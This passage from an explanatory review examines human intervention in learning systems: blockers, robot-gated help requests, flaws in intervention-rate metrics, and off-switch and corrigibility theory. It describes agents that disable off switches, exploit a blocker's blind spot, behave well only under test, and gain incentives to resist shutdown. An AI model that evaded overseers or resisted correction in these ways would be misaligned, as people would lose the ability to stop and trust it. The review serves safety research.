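Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that already avoided them this well, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. A safer learner can therefore need more supervision, because the Blocker has fewer dangerous moments to learn from. For Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers estimate that a human would have to watch for at least a year, because the agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with dangerous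 ledges.

They also chose only catastrophes that the overseer could avert at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive error can occur hundreds of frames earlier.

Later work has reduced some of these problems. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) describes a blocker trained on data from an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment. After 1,000 steps of human oversight, this blocker agreed with the human 89% of the time, compared with 78% for one trained on an ordinary agent's data. In two small grid worlds, the full system had 7 and 22 catastrophes, while an ordinary agent with a blocker had 54 and 157. Much of the improvement came from the planning, which reduced catastrophes even without a blocker. Averaged over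 four amounts of training data, both kinds of blocker caught about 98% of dangerous actions, so the advantage of the one trained on the planning agent's data was mainly that it raised fewer false alarms.

In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) addressed dangers that can't be avoided if the system waits until the last moment to act. Their system predicts several steps ahead and replaces the agent's action if the predicted path looks catastrophic. In one test, a puck accelerated too slowly to avoid a barrier once the puck was close. The system had fewer catastrophes than a version of the method by Saunders and colleagues, although it also used different penalties and explored differently.

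*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) moves much of the trial and error into a simulator learned from data. This reduced unsafe behaviour during training about tenfold compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, but people still had to be able to recognise unsafe states.

The automatic check that Anthropic uses in Claude Code is a current commercial counterpart of the Blocker. In the experiment where paid testers blocked 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, the check blocked 89% of the same commands and did no worse in long sessions. It evidently works better than having a person approve every command, but it still missed about one in nine of the dangerous ones, which would not meet the standard of zero catastrophes.

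### Letting the robot ask for help

Robot-gated methods save human time by asking for help only at certain moments. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, use two tests to choose those moments:

- Novelty is the disagreement among an ensemble of policies, much like the doubt in HG-DAgger.
- Risk is 1 − Q(s, a), where Q estimates the probability that the robot will reach its goal, with later success counting for less.

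The robot asks for help if either number exceeds its threshold. It needs the risk test because a familiar state can still be difficult, for example when it has to fit a ring over a peg. The human sets a budget, such as help on 1% of steps, and the algorithm sets each threshold so that about 1% of the states the robot has visited exceed it. The robot takes back control once its proposed action is close to the human's and its risk is below the median.

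Hoque and colleagues compared this with other methods on a simulated ring-and-peg task. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger are earlier methods that bring in the human when they predict a large difference between the robot's action and the human's.

| Method | Who starts an intervention | Success without help, 100 trials | Success with help, 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | – | 24% | – |
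| SafeDAgger | Robot | 24% | 85% |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 48% | 55% |
| HG-DAgger | Human | 57% | 100% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 73% | 100% |

Removing either test reduced ThriftyDAgger's unaided success rate to 49%. However, its human supervisor took about 44 actions per successful training episode, compared with 20 for HG-DAgger, so the extra data may explain some of its lead. The gap was smaller on a real surgical robot that threaded a cable around pegs, where ThriftyDAgger succeeded unaided in 12 of 15 trials and HG-DAgger in 10.

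The benefit is clearer when one person supervises several robots. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots. With ThriftyDAgger, they played a card-matching game when no robot needed them, and the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average. With HG-DAgger, the robots completed only 5.1, even though people had no game to play and could watch them continuously.

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, train the robot to predict when the human would step in. Their method, AIM, begins with one or two human-gated runs, then trains a critic to give the human's action a value of −1 and the robot's action a value of +1 if the two differ too much. Bootstrapping spreads these values to earlier states, so the robot can request help before making a mistake. It does so when the value of its proposed action exceeds a threshold,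 set at the top 5% of values in states it has visited.

After 2,000 steps involving the expert in the MetaDrive driving simulator, AIM succeeded in 82% of tests run without the expert's help, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 61% for HG-DAgger. In a grid world with closed doors, AIM reached 63% and ThriftyDAgger 42%. The step limit counted watching as well as steering, so in MetaDrive HG-DAgger received less than half as many expert actions as AIM. The comparison is fair if watching takes as much effort as demonstrating. The experts were neural networks, so the experiments don't show whether AIM can predict when a real person would step in.

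### What a request for help leaves out

The timing of a request depends on the robot's estimates, not the human's judgement, so EIL and RLIF can't use it in their usual way. If a robot asks for help because a state is unfamiliar, RLIF would penalize an action that nobody had objected to. EIL, in turn, can't treat the absence of a request as the human's approval.

The end of an intervention also loses its meaning if control returns to the robot automatically, because it no longer shows that the person found the robot's next action acceptable. *AutoIntervene* (2026) returns control once the robot's state and proposed action resemble its demonstrations. After two rounds of corrections, this raised average success on seven tasks by 49.1 percentage points, more than manual switching did.

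A more serious safety problem is that a robot can be confident and wrong. In one drive analysed by Cai and colleagues, the car in front suddenly turned right and the expert saw a need to intervene, but the uncertainty test didn't trigger a request for help because the policies in the ensemble agreed closely enough. It did trigger one on a later curve that the learner could handle. Like HG-DAgger's doubt metric, the test misses any mistake that all the policies share, and a learned risk estimate can miss it too.

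AIM handled both of these cases correctly, but its simulated expert intervened whenever the expert's action differed enough from the learner's. AIM therefore learned to predict disagreement, which isn't always a sign of danger. If a kind of danger never appears in the early runs or later corrections, AIM may also fail to ask for help when it arises, and the human is no longer watching to catch it.

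One response is to base the request for help on something other than the learner's own confidence. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a separate model that estimates progress from camera images and a written description of the task. The robot asks for help if progress drops sharply or stops increasing. At its most accurate settings, this test averaged at least 96% accuracy over successful and failed runs on each of four simulated tasks, better than ThriftyDAgger and the other methods compared. It also needs no recalibration when the policy changes. But progress often drops because the robot has already let an object slip, so the request may come too late to save a glass or avoid a wall, even if there is still time to pick up a dropped block.

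A robot can ask for help and still let the human take over. *UniIntervene++* trains a separate agent to decide when to intervene, what to do and when to return control, but keeps human takeover as a backstop, which adds safety only if someone is still watching.

### Why fewer takeovers are weak evidence of safety

The intervention rate is a poor measure of safety, although people usually need to intervene less as a learner improves. *Easy-IIL* (2026) uses the share of actions taken by the human to measure the human's workload, and measures the robot's success separately. For ThriftyDAgger, the rate is an even worse measure of safety because the human chooses it in advance. *Physical AI* notes that the method's effectiveness depends on how accurate its novelty and risk estimates are.

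An invented example shows the problem in a human-gated system. Suppose a car makes 100 serious mistakes in 10,000 kilometres. The overseer stops 90 of them and also takes over needlessly 20 times, for a total of 110 takeovers. Later the total halves to 55, which could happen in several ways:

| What changed | Mistakes made | Mistakes stopped | Needless takeovers | Mistakes missed | Mistakes on the original roads |
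|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 90 | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| The car drives better | 50 | 45 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| The roads are easier | 50 | 45 | 10 | 5 | 100 |
| The overseer is tired | 100 | 45 | 10 | 55 | 100 |
| The overseer tolerates more | 100 | 50 | 5 | 50 | 100 |

The intervention rate is the same in the last four rows, but the car has become safer in only one of them. With a tired overseer, the number of mistakes nobody stops rises from 10 to 55 while the intervention rate falls. The car could also do worse driving alone than the last column suggests, because an uncorrected mistake can lead to others.

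The Claude Code experiment is a real example of a tired overseer. Every session contained one planted dangerous command, but testers blocked about 70% fewer commands in long sessions than in short ones. Someone who counted only the blocked commands might wrongly conclude that the agent had become safer.

California has stopped using takeovers as a general measure for self-driving cars. Companies testing them used to report every "disengagement", which the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes as a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology failed or safety required it. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that in practice the reports also covered precautionary and routine takeovers and didn't provide meaningful insights into safety. A cautious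 company could therefore look worse than a careless one. Companies must now report takeovers that respond to a system failure, along with hard braking, distance travelled and cases where a driverless car gets stuck in traffic.

### Testing without the overseer

In the ring-and-peg results from Hoque and colleagues, SafeDAgger's policy succeeded more than three times as often with human help as without it, and the policies from HG-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger looked flawless only with help. Success rates with help measure the human and robot together, so they can hide how often the policy would fail alone.

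A test without an overseer, where nobody interrupts the robot's mistakes, shows whether the robot can recover from situations that the overseer would normally prevent. It also shows whether the robot completes the task at all, since a policy that does nothing useful might never be stopped. Researchers need to test every version of the policy under the same conditions so that the results are comparable, and include some conditions that it didn't encounter in training. Cai and colleagues tested their driving policies this way, without an overseer and on roads separate from those used in training.

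When failure would be dangerous, such tests have to begin in simulation or somewhere a crash can do little harm. On a public road, a safety driver can stay in the car and intervene only to prevent an accident, and each necessary intervention counts as a failure. Researchers can also record what a policy attempts while a blocker prevents it from doing harm. Saunders and colleagues used this method to find that their apparently perfect Pong agent was still attempting catastrophes. Researchers can measure the overseer's attention separately by planting known dangers, as in the Claude Code experiment.

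These tests need to be large. Even after 20 successes in 20 independent trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. California's new rules require 50,000 miles of testing with a driver before a light vehicle can test without one. Even if a car drove itself that far without a serious failure, the same calculation would only rule out rates above about one failure per 17,000 miles, and only for similar conditions.

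Unusual conditions can also affect many vehicles at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights and left driverless Waymo cars stopped in the road. With a safety driver in each car, the same problem might have appeared in the records as a series of brief takeovers.

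## Does learning from interventions make a system resist them?

A car's intervention rate falls when the car drives better, but also when its overseer catches fewer mistakes. RLIF scores the action before each takeover as −1, so it favors driving acceptably and seeking out places where the overseer can't or doesn't step in equally.

A system can learn to avoid interventions without any concept of an overseer. Its actions only have to lead to different situations, some with fewer takeovers than others. The robot arm that learned to insert a peg with RLIF had little choice between such situations. The Road Runner agent had more, and it ended up in a corner of the screen where the Blocker missed the danger, though mainly because dying there led to more points.

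*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes a similar risk for agents trained on users' approval. If people stop checking the work carefully, their approval becomes a worse signal, and training on it can reinforce whatever made them less careful, even if developers don't intend this. The paper presents this feedback loop as a possibility and doesn't measure it.

### An incentive without a penalty

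Removing the penalty doesn't remove the incentive to avoid interruptions, because an interruption can also reduce the learner's task reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Fetching a box therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though nobody wanted to discourage it from going out.

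Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that the same incentive exists for almost any goal that an agent treats as settled. The goal is less likely to be achieved if people might override the agent, so the agent has a reason to make overrides less likely. Caring about human welfare doesn't fully remove this incentive, because the agent can make overrides less likely without harming anyone. Clark's argument doesn't establish how strong the incentive is, and Clark acknowledges that researchers dispute how often real systems have settled goals.

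### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to keep interruptions from affecting what the learner considers best. They model an interruption as a temporary change of policy:

π_actual(a | s) = θ · I(s) · π_int(a | s) + [1 − θ · I(s)] · π(a | s)

Here π is the learner's own policy, π_int is the policy it must follow during an interruption, I(s) is the chance that an interruption is called for in state s, and θ is the chance that the interruption then takes effect. The learner is safely interruptible if π eventually becomes as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions, even though interruptions affected the learner's experience. For example, the warehouse robot should keep going out for boxes despite the rain.

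Whether this happens can depend on a single term in the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two classic ways to learn action values, and they move each estimate towards different targets:

- Q-learning: r + γ · (value of the best action in the next state)
- Sarsa: r + γ · (value of the action that actually happens next)

During an interruption, the system takes the action the overseer imposes. Sarsa therefore includes the reward lost to interruptions in its values, whereas Q-learning leaves it out.

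In an example from the proof, a learner can earn 0.9 at every step in one place, or 1 at every step on a route where it may be interrupted. An interrupted step earns 0. With γ = 0.5, the first option is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8, and the second is worth 2 if nobody interrupts. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, the second is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa learns to avoid the route, while Q-learning still estimates its value as 2 and takes it. Orseau and Armstrong's corrected version of Sarsa, Safe Sarsa, uses an action drawn from the learner's own policy in place of the imposed one.

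Their proofs require the learner to keep trying every action in every state, which constant interruptions could prevent. The stop button must therefore sometimes fail during training, though less and less often. In one schedule, it fails with probability k/log t after t steps, where k is at most 1. With k = 0.1, that is about 1.4% after 1,000 steps and 0.7% after a million, which is a drawback in a safety device. They also prove a weaker guarantee for an idealised agent that learns to do well in any deterministic, computable environment. They leave open whether methods that search directly for a good policy, without learning values, can easily have this property.

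Safe interruptibility assumes that the reward is already correct and that interruptions carry no information about the learner's behaviour. These assumptions fit an interruption caused by rain, but not one where a person grabs the wheel because the car is drifting towards a wall. EIL and RLIF are designed to learn from the person's judgement that the car is going wrong, and a learner that ignored it would have to learn to avoid the wall some other way.

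RLIF's critic uses the same kind of target as Safe Sarsa, with the next action taken from the learner's own policy. RLIF still isn't safely interruptible, because the −1 for an intervention is part of the reward, and changing the next action in the target can't remove it. HIL-SERL comes closer because it doesn't score takeovers, but the proofs of safe interruptibility cover lookup tables with endless exploration, not neural networks trained for a few hours.

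### How four algorithms respond to overrides

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) extended this analysis to any situation where the action executed can differ from the one the policy chose. They trained four algorithms in two small grid worlds. In the first, a supervisor may stop the agent before it reaches its goal unless the agent disables its off switch. In the second, the agent can get a small reward by drinking whisky, after which many of its actions are random.

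| Algorithm | What it assumes about the next action | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best one | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | The policy's own choice | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one carried out | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Nothing, as it scores whole policies | Yes | No |

Virtual Sarsa is essentially Safe Sarsa, and empirical Sarsa is ordinary Sarsa. Researchers had suspected that the crucial difference was between off-policy algorithms, such as Q-learning, and on-policy ones, which learn from what the current policy does. The table contradicts this, because virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still does not interfere with the switch.

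No algorithm got both tasks right. One that ignores changes to its actions has no incentive to prevent an override, but it also doesn't learn that whisky or a damaged motor will stop it from carrying out the actions it chooses. A designer can sometimes fix this by treating the whisky's effects as part of the environment and only the supervisor's overrides as changes to the action, but this requires deciding in advance which disturbances the learner should ignore.

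A third test used a flawed reward function that gave extra reward for exploiting a loophole. A supervisor checked each policy in simulation and aborted the real task if the policy exploited the loophole there. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa kept trying to exploit it, and the supervisor caught them every time. Evolution strategies earned the most reward by behaving properly in the simulation and exploiting the loophole in the real task. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa preferable despite their low scores, because they made the flaw in the reward obvious.

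*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a paper on drones, calls research on modified actions the closest formal match to the interruptions it studies.

### The off-switch game

Instead of ignoring an interruption, a learner could treat it as information about what the overseer wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study when this would give a robot a reason to leave its off switch working. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. It wants to maximise U but doesn't know its value, while the human does. The robot can:

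- act without asking, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the action and defer to the human, which is worth U if the human allows it and 0 if the human switches the robot off

Suppose the robot thinks the value of its action, U, is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Acting is worth 0 on average, and so is switching off. If the robot defers, a rational human allows the action only when U is positive. This happens half the time, and positive values average 0.5, so deferring is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The human blocks only harmful actions, so the robot has no reason to disable the switch.

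Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by deferring to a rational human than by acting or switching itself off, and does strictly better if it thinks U could be either positive or negative. The result depends on the human's decision being related to U. If the off switch were triggered at random, deferring could never beat the better of the other two options.

Now add a penalty c each time the human overrides the robot. This happens half the time, so deferring is worth

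0.25 − 0.5c

Asking the human stops being worthwhile when the penalty c reaches 0.5. With a penalty of 1, asking would be worth −0.25, so the robot would do better to act without asking or to switch itself off. The human's decision is as informative as before, but the robot is now penalized for receiving it.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, discusses two similar cases in which an assistant called Rob is unsure how much Alice would like an expensive hotel. Adding the same penalty to them gives these results:

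| Range of possible payoffs | Acting | Deferring, no penalty | Penalty at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 5 |

In each case, the limit on the penalty equals the average harm that an override prevents. In the last row, the bookings Alice would reject are worth −5 on average, so Rob has no reason to ask if the penalty for a rejection is more than 5. A fixed penalty therefore reduces deference most when the learner expects its remaining mistakes to be small.

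Asking may take time or effort even without an explicit penalty. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) credits Freedman and Gleave with showing that the original result holds only if getting human feedback carries no penalty, including time or effort. Freedman and Gleave's 2022 post is titled *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*. CIRL is the broader framework behind the game, and corrigibility means letting people correct or stop the system.

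### When the overseer makes mistakes

An undecided robot can gain from deferring even to a human who makes mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε, deferring in the first example is worth 0.25 × (1 − 2ε), which is positive as long as the human is wrong less than half the time.

It matters much more when the robot is already confident. In Neth's last example, Rob is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel. Deferring is then worth

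0.9 × 45 × (1 − ε) − 0.1 × 5 × ε = 40.5 − 41ε

Acting is worth 40, so Rob should book without asking once Alice's error rate exceeds about 1.2%. People probably err more often than that. In the shape-sorting study, participants needlessly corrected about 10% of a competent robot's good attempts.

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) derive when a robot should defer to a human, for any belief the robot holds and any pattern of human error. If the robot would otherwise act, deferring is better when the harm the human would prevent outweighs the good the human would mistakenly block. Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool, and it should not let the toddler switch it off.

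Neth replies that this is reassuring only if the robot's initial beliefs are sensible. Designers hoped that uncertainty would spare them from specifying human preferences correctly, but now they have to specify the right beliefs about those preferences, which may be just as hard. Deferring to Alice means doing what she decides, and a confident Rob could listen to her and then book anyway.

### When the learner is sure or knows more

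A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by deferring to the human. If it is sure that an action is worth 0.8 and there is a 5% chance that the human will block it, deferring is worth 0.76. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that such a robot will defer only to a perfectly rational human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that when the human isn't fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

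The certainty can also be mistaken. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example where a programming error reverses a sign in the robot's reward function in 10% of cases. The robot is still unsure which of two things the human wants, but the error makes the same action look best either way. A shutdown command changes its beliefs about the human but not its choice. When the error occurs, the human loses 50 points from the action half the time, which is enough to make the game a losing one whatever the human does.

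Private information creates a different problem. Garber and colleagues describe an assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs operating system version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

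If the assistant always asks, a rational human allows the code to run only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. Always deferring is therefore not the best policy, even though the assistant shares the human's goals exactly and the human reasons perfectly. Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information doesn't reliably increase deference and can sometimes reduce it.

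*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives conditions under which a robot that learns human preferences would still shut down when a vigilant human would ask it to. Two of these conditions are that the robot knows what the human has observed and that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown. Both are hard to meet in interactive imitation learning, where overseers often see things the learner's sensors miss and sometimes take over needlessly.

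### What the main remedies give up

Treating interventions as evidence removes the penalty for being stopped. Reward-rational choice does this by interpreting a press of the off switch as a choice that reveals the person's preferences. However, the robot's deference then depends on its uncertainty, which good corrections reduce. A robot that starts out unsure where its action's payoff falls between −1 and 1 gains 0.25 by asking, but one that has learned its action is almost certainly good gains very little. Designers can't simply keep the robot uncertain, because a robot with too little confidence is less useful, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found.

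A second option is to learn from the correction but not from the stop, as HG-DAgger does. Its training objective doesn't reward the policy for avoiding takeovers, so it creates no incentive to prevent them. But the policy also doesn't learn from the human's judgement that the driving before the takeover was bad. Reward-based learners that ignore overrides miss this judgement too, and they fail to account for damage in the whisky test.

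Staying close to a trusted policy limits how far the incentive can move the learner. RIFT does this while still penalising stops, and it landed the lunar lander where RLIF only hovered. But the penalty can favour bad behaviour that the trusted policy already shows out of the overseer's view. Suppose that policy behaves well 60% of the time, badly in view 30%, and badly out of view 10%. If training removes everything the overseer stops and keeps the other proportions, the learner behaves well 86% of the time and badly out of view 14%. Bad behaviour has fallen from 40% to 14%, but the overseer can't see any of what remains. Staying close to the trusted policy also limits improvements that nobody would object to.

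Compensating the learner for a stop is difficult. Carey considers giving the robot the reward it expected from carrying on. The robot will then avoid situations where the switch works if doing so brings even a tiny benefit. A large fixed reward for shutting down instead makes the robot shut down even when it is working properly.

### Keeping the switch separate from the task

Several recent proposals make deference a goal in its own right. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent separate rewards for deferring to the human and for keeping the off switch working, and both take priority over the task. These rewards guarantee deference in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game, without relying on uncertainty about preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) aims to make any goal compatible with shutdown, including goals that don't match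 what people want.

A system that gives deference priority also obeys mistaken stops, but the loss can be small. If Alice makes the wrong choice 2% of the time, always deferring lowers the expected payoff from 40 to about 39.7. The loss would be larger if stopping were itself dangerous, for instance in the middle of a motorway.

Engineers can also build a stop that doesn't depend on the learner's decision. In Carey's example, hard-coding the robot to obey the shutdown command raises the game's average score from a loss to 0.9 points. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends this approach for AI agents, using override mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent can't tamper with. But the incentive to avoid intervention remains. Carey's faulty robot goes back to causing harm if it can avoid the states where the command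 works, so a penalty for interventions could still undermine a reliable switch.

Researchers also disagree about whether a system should ever invite an interruption. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks for agents that neither prevent nor cause the pressing of a shutdown button, and proves that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often do one or the other. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement not to cause a shutdown request, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage one. A robot that asks for help, as ThriftyDAgger's does, causes interventions on purpose, so penalising those interventions would teach it to stop asking.
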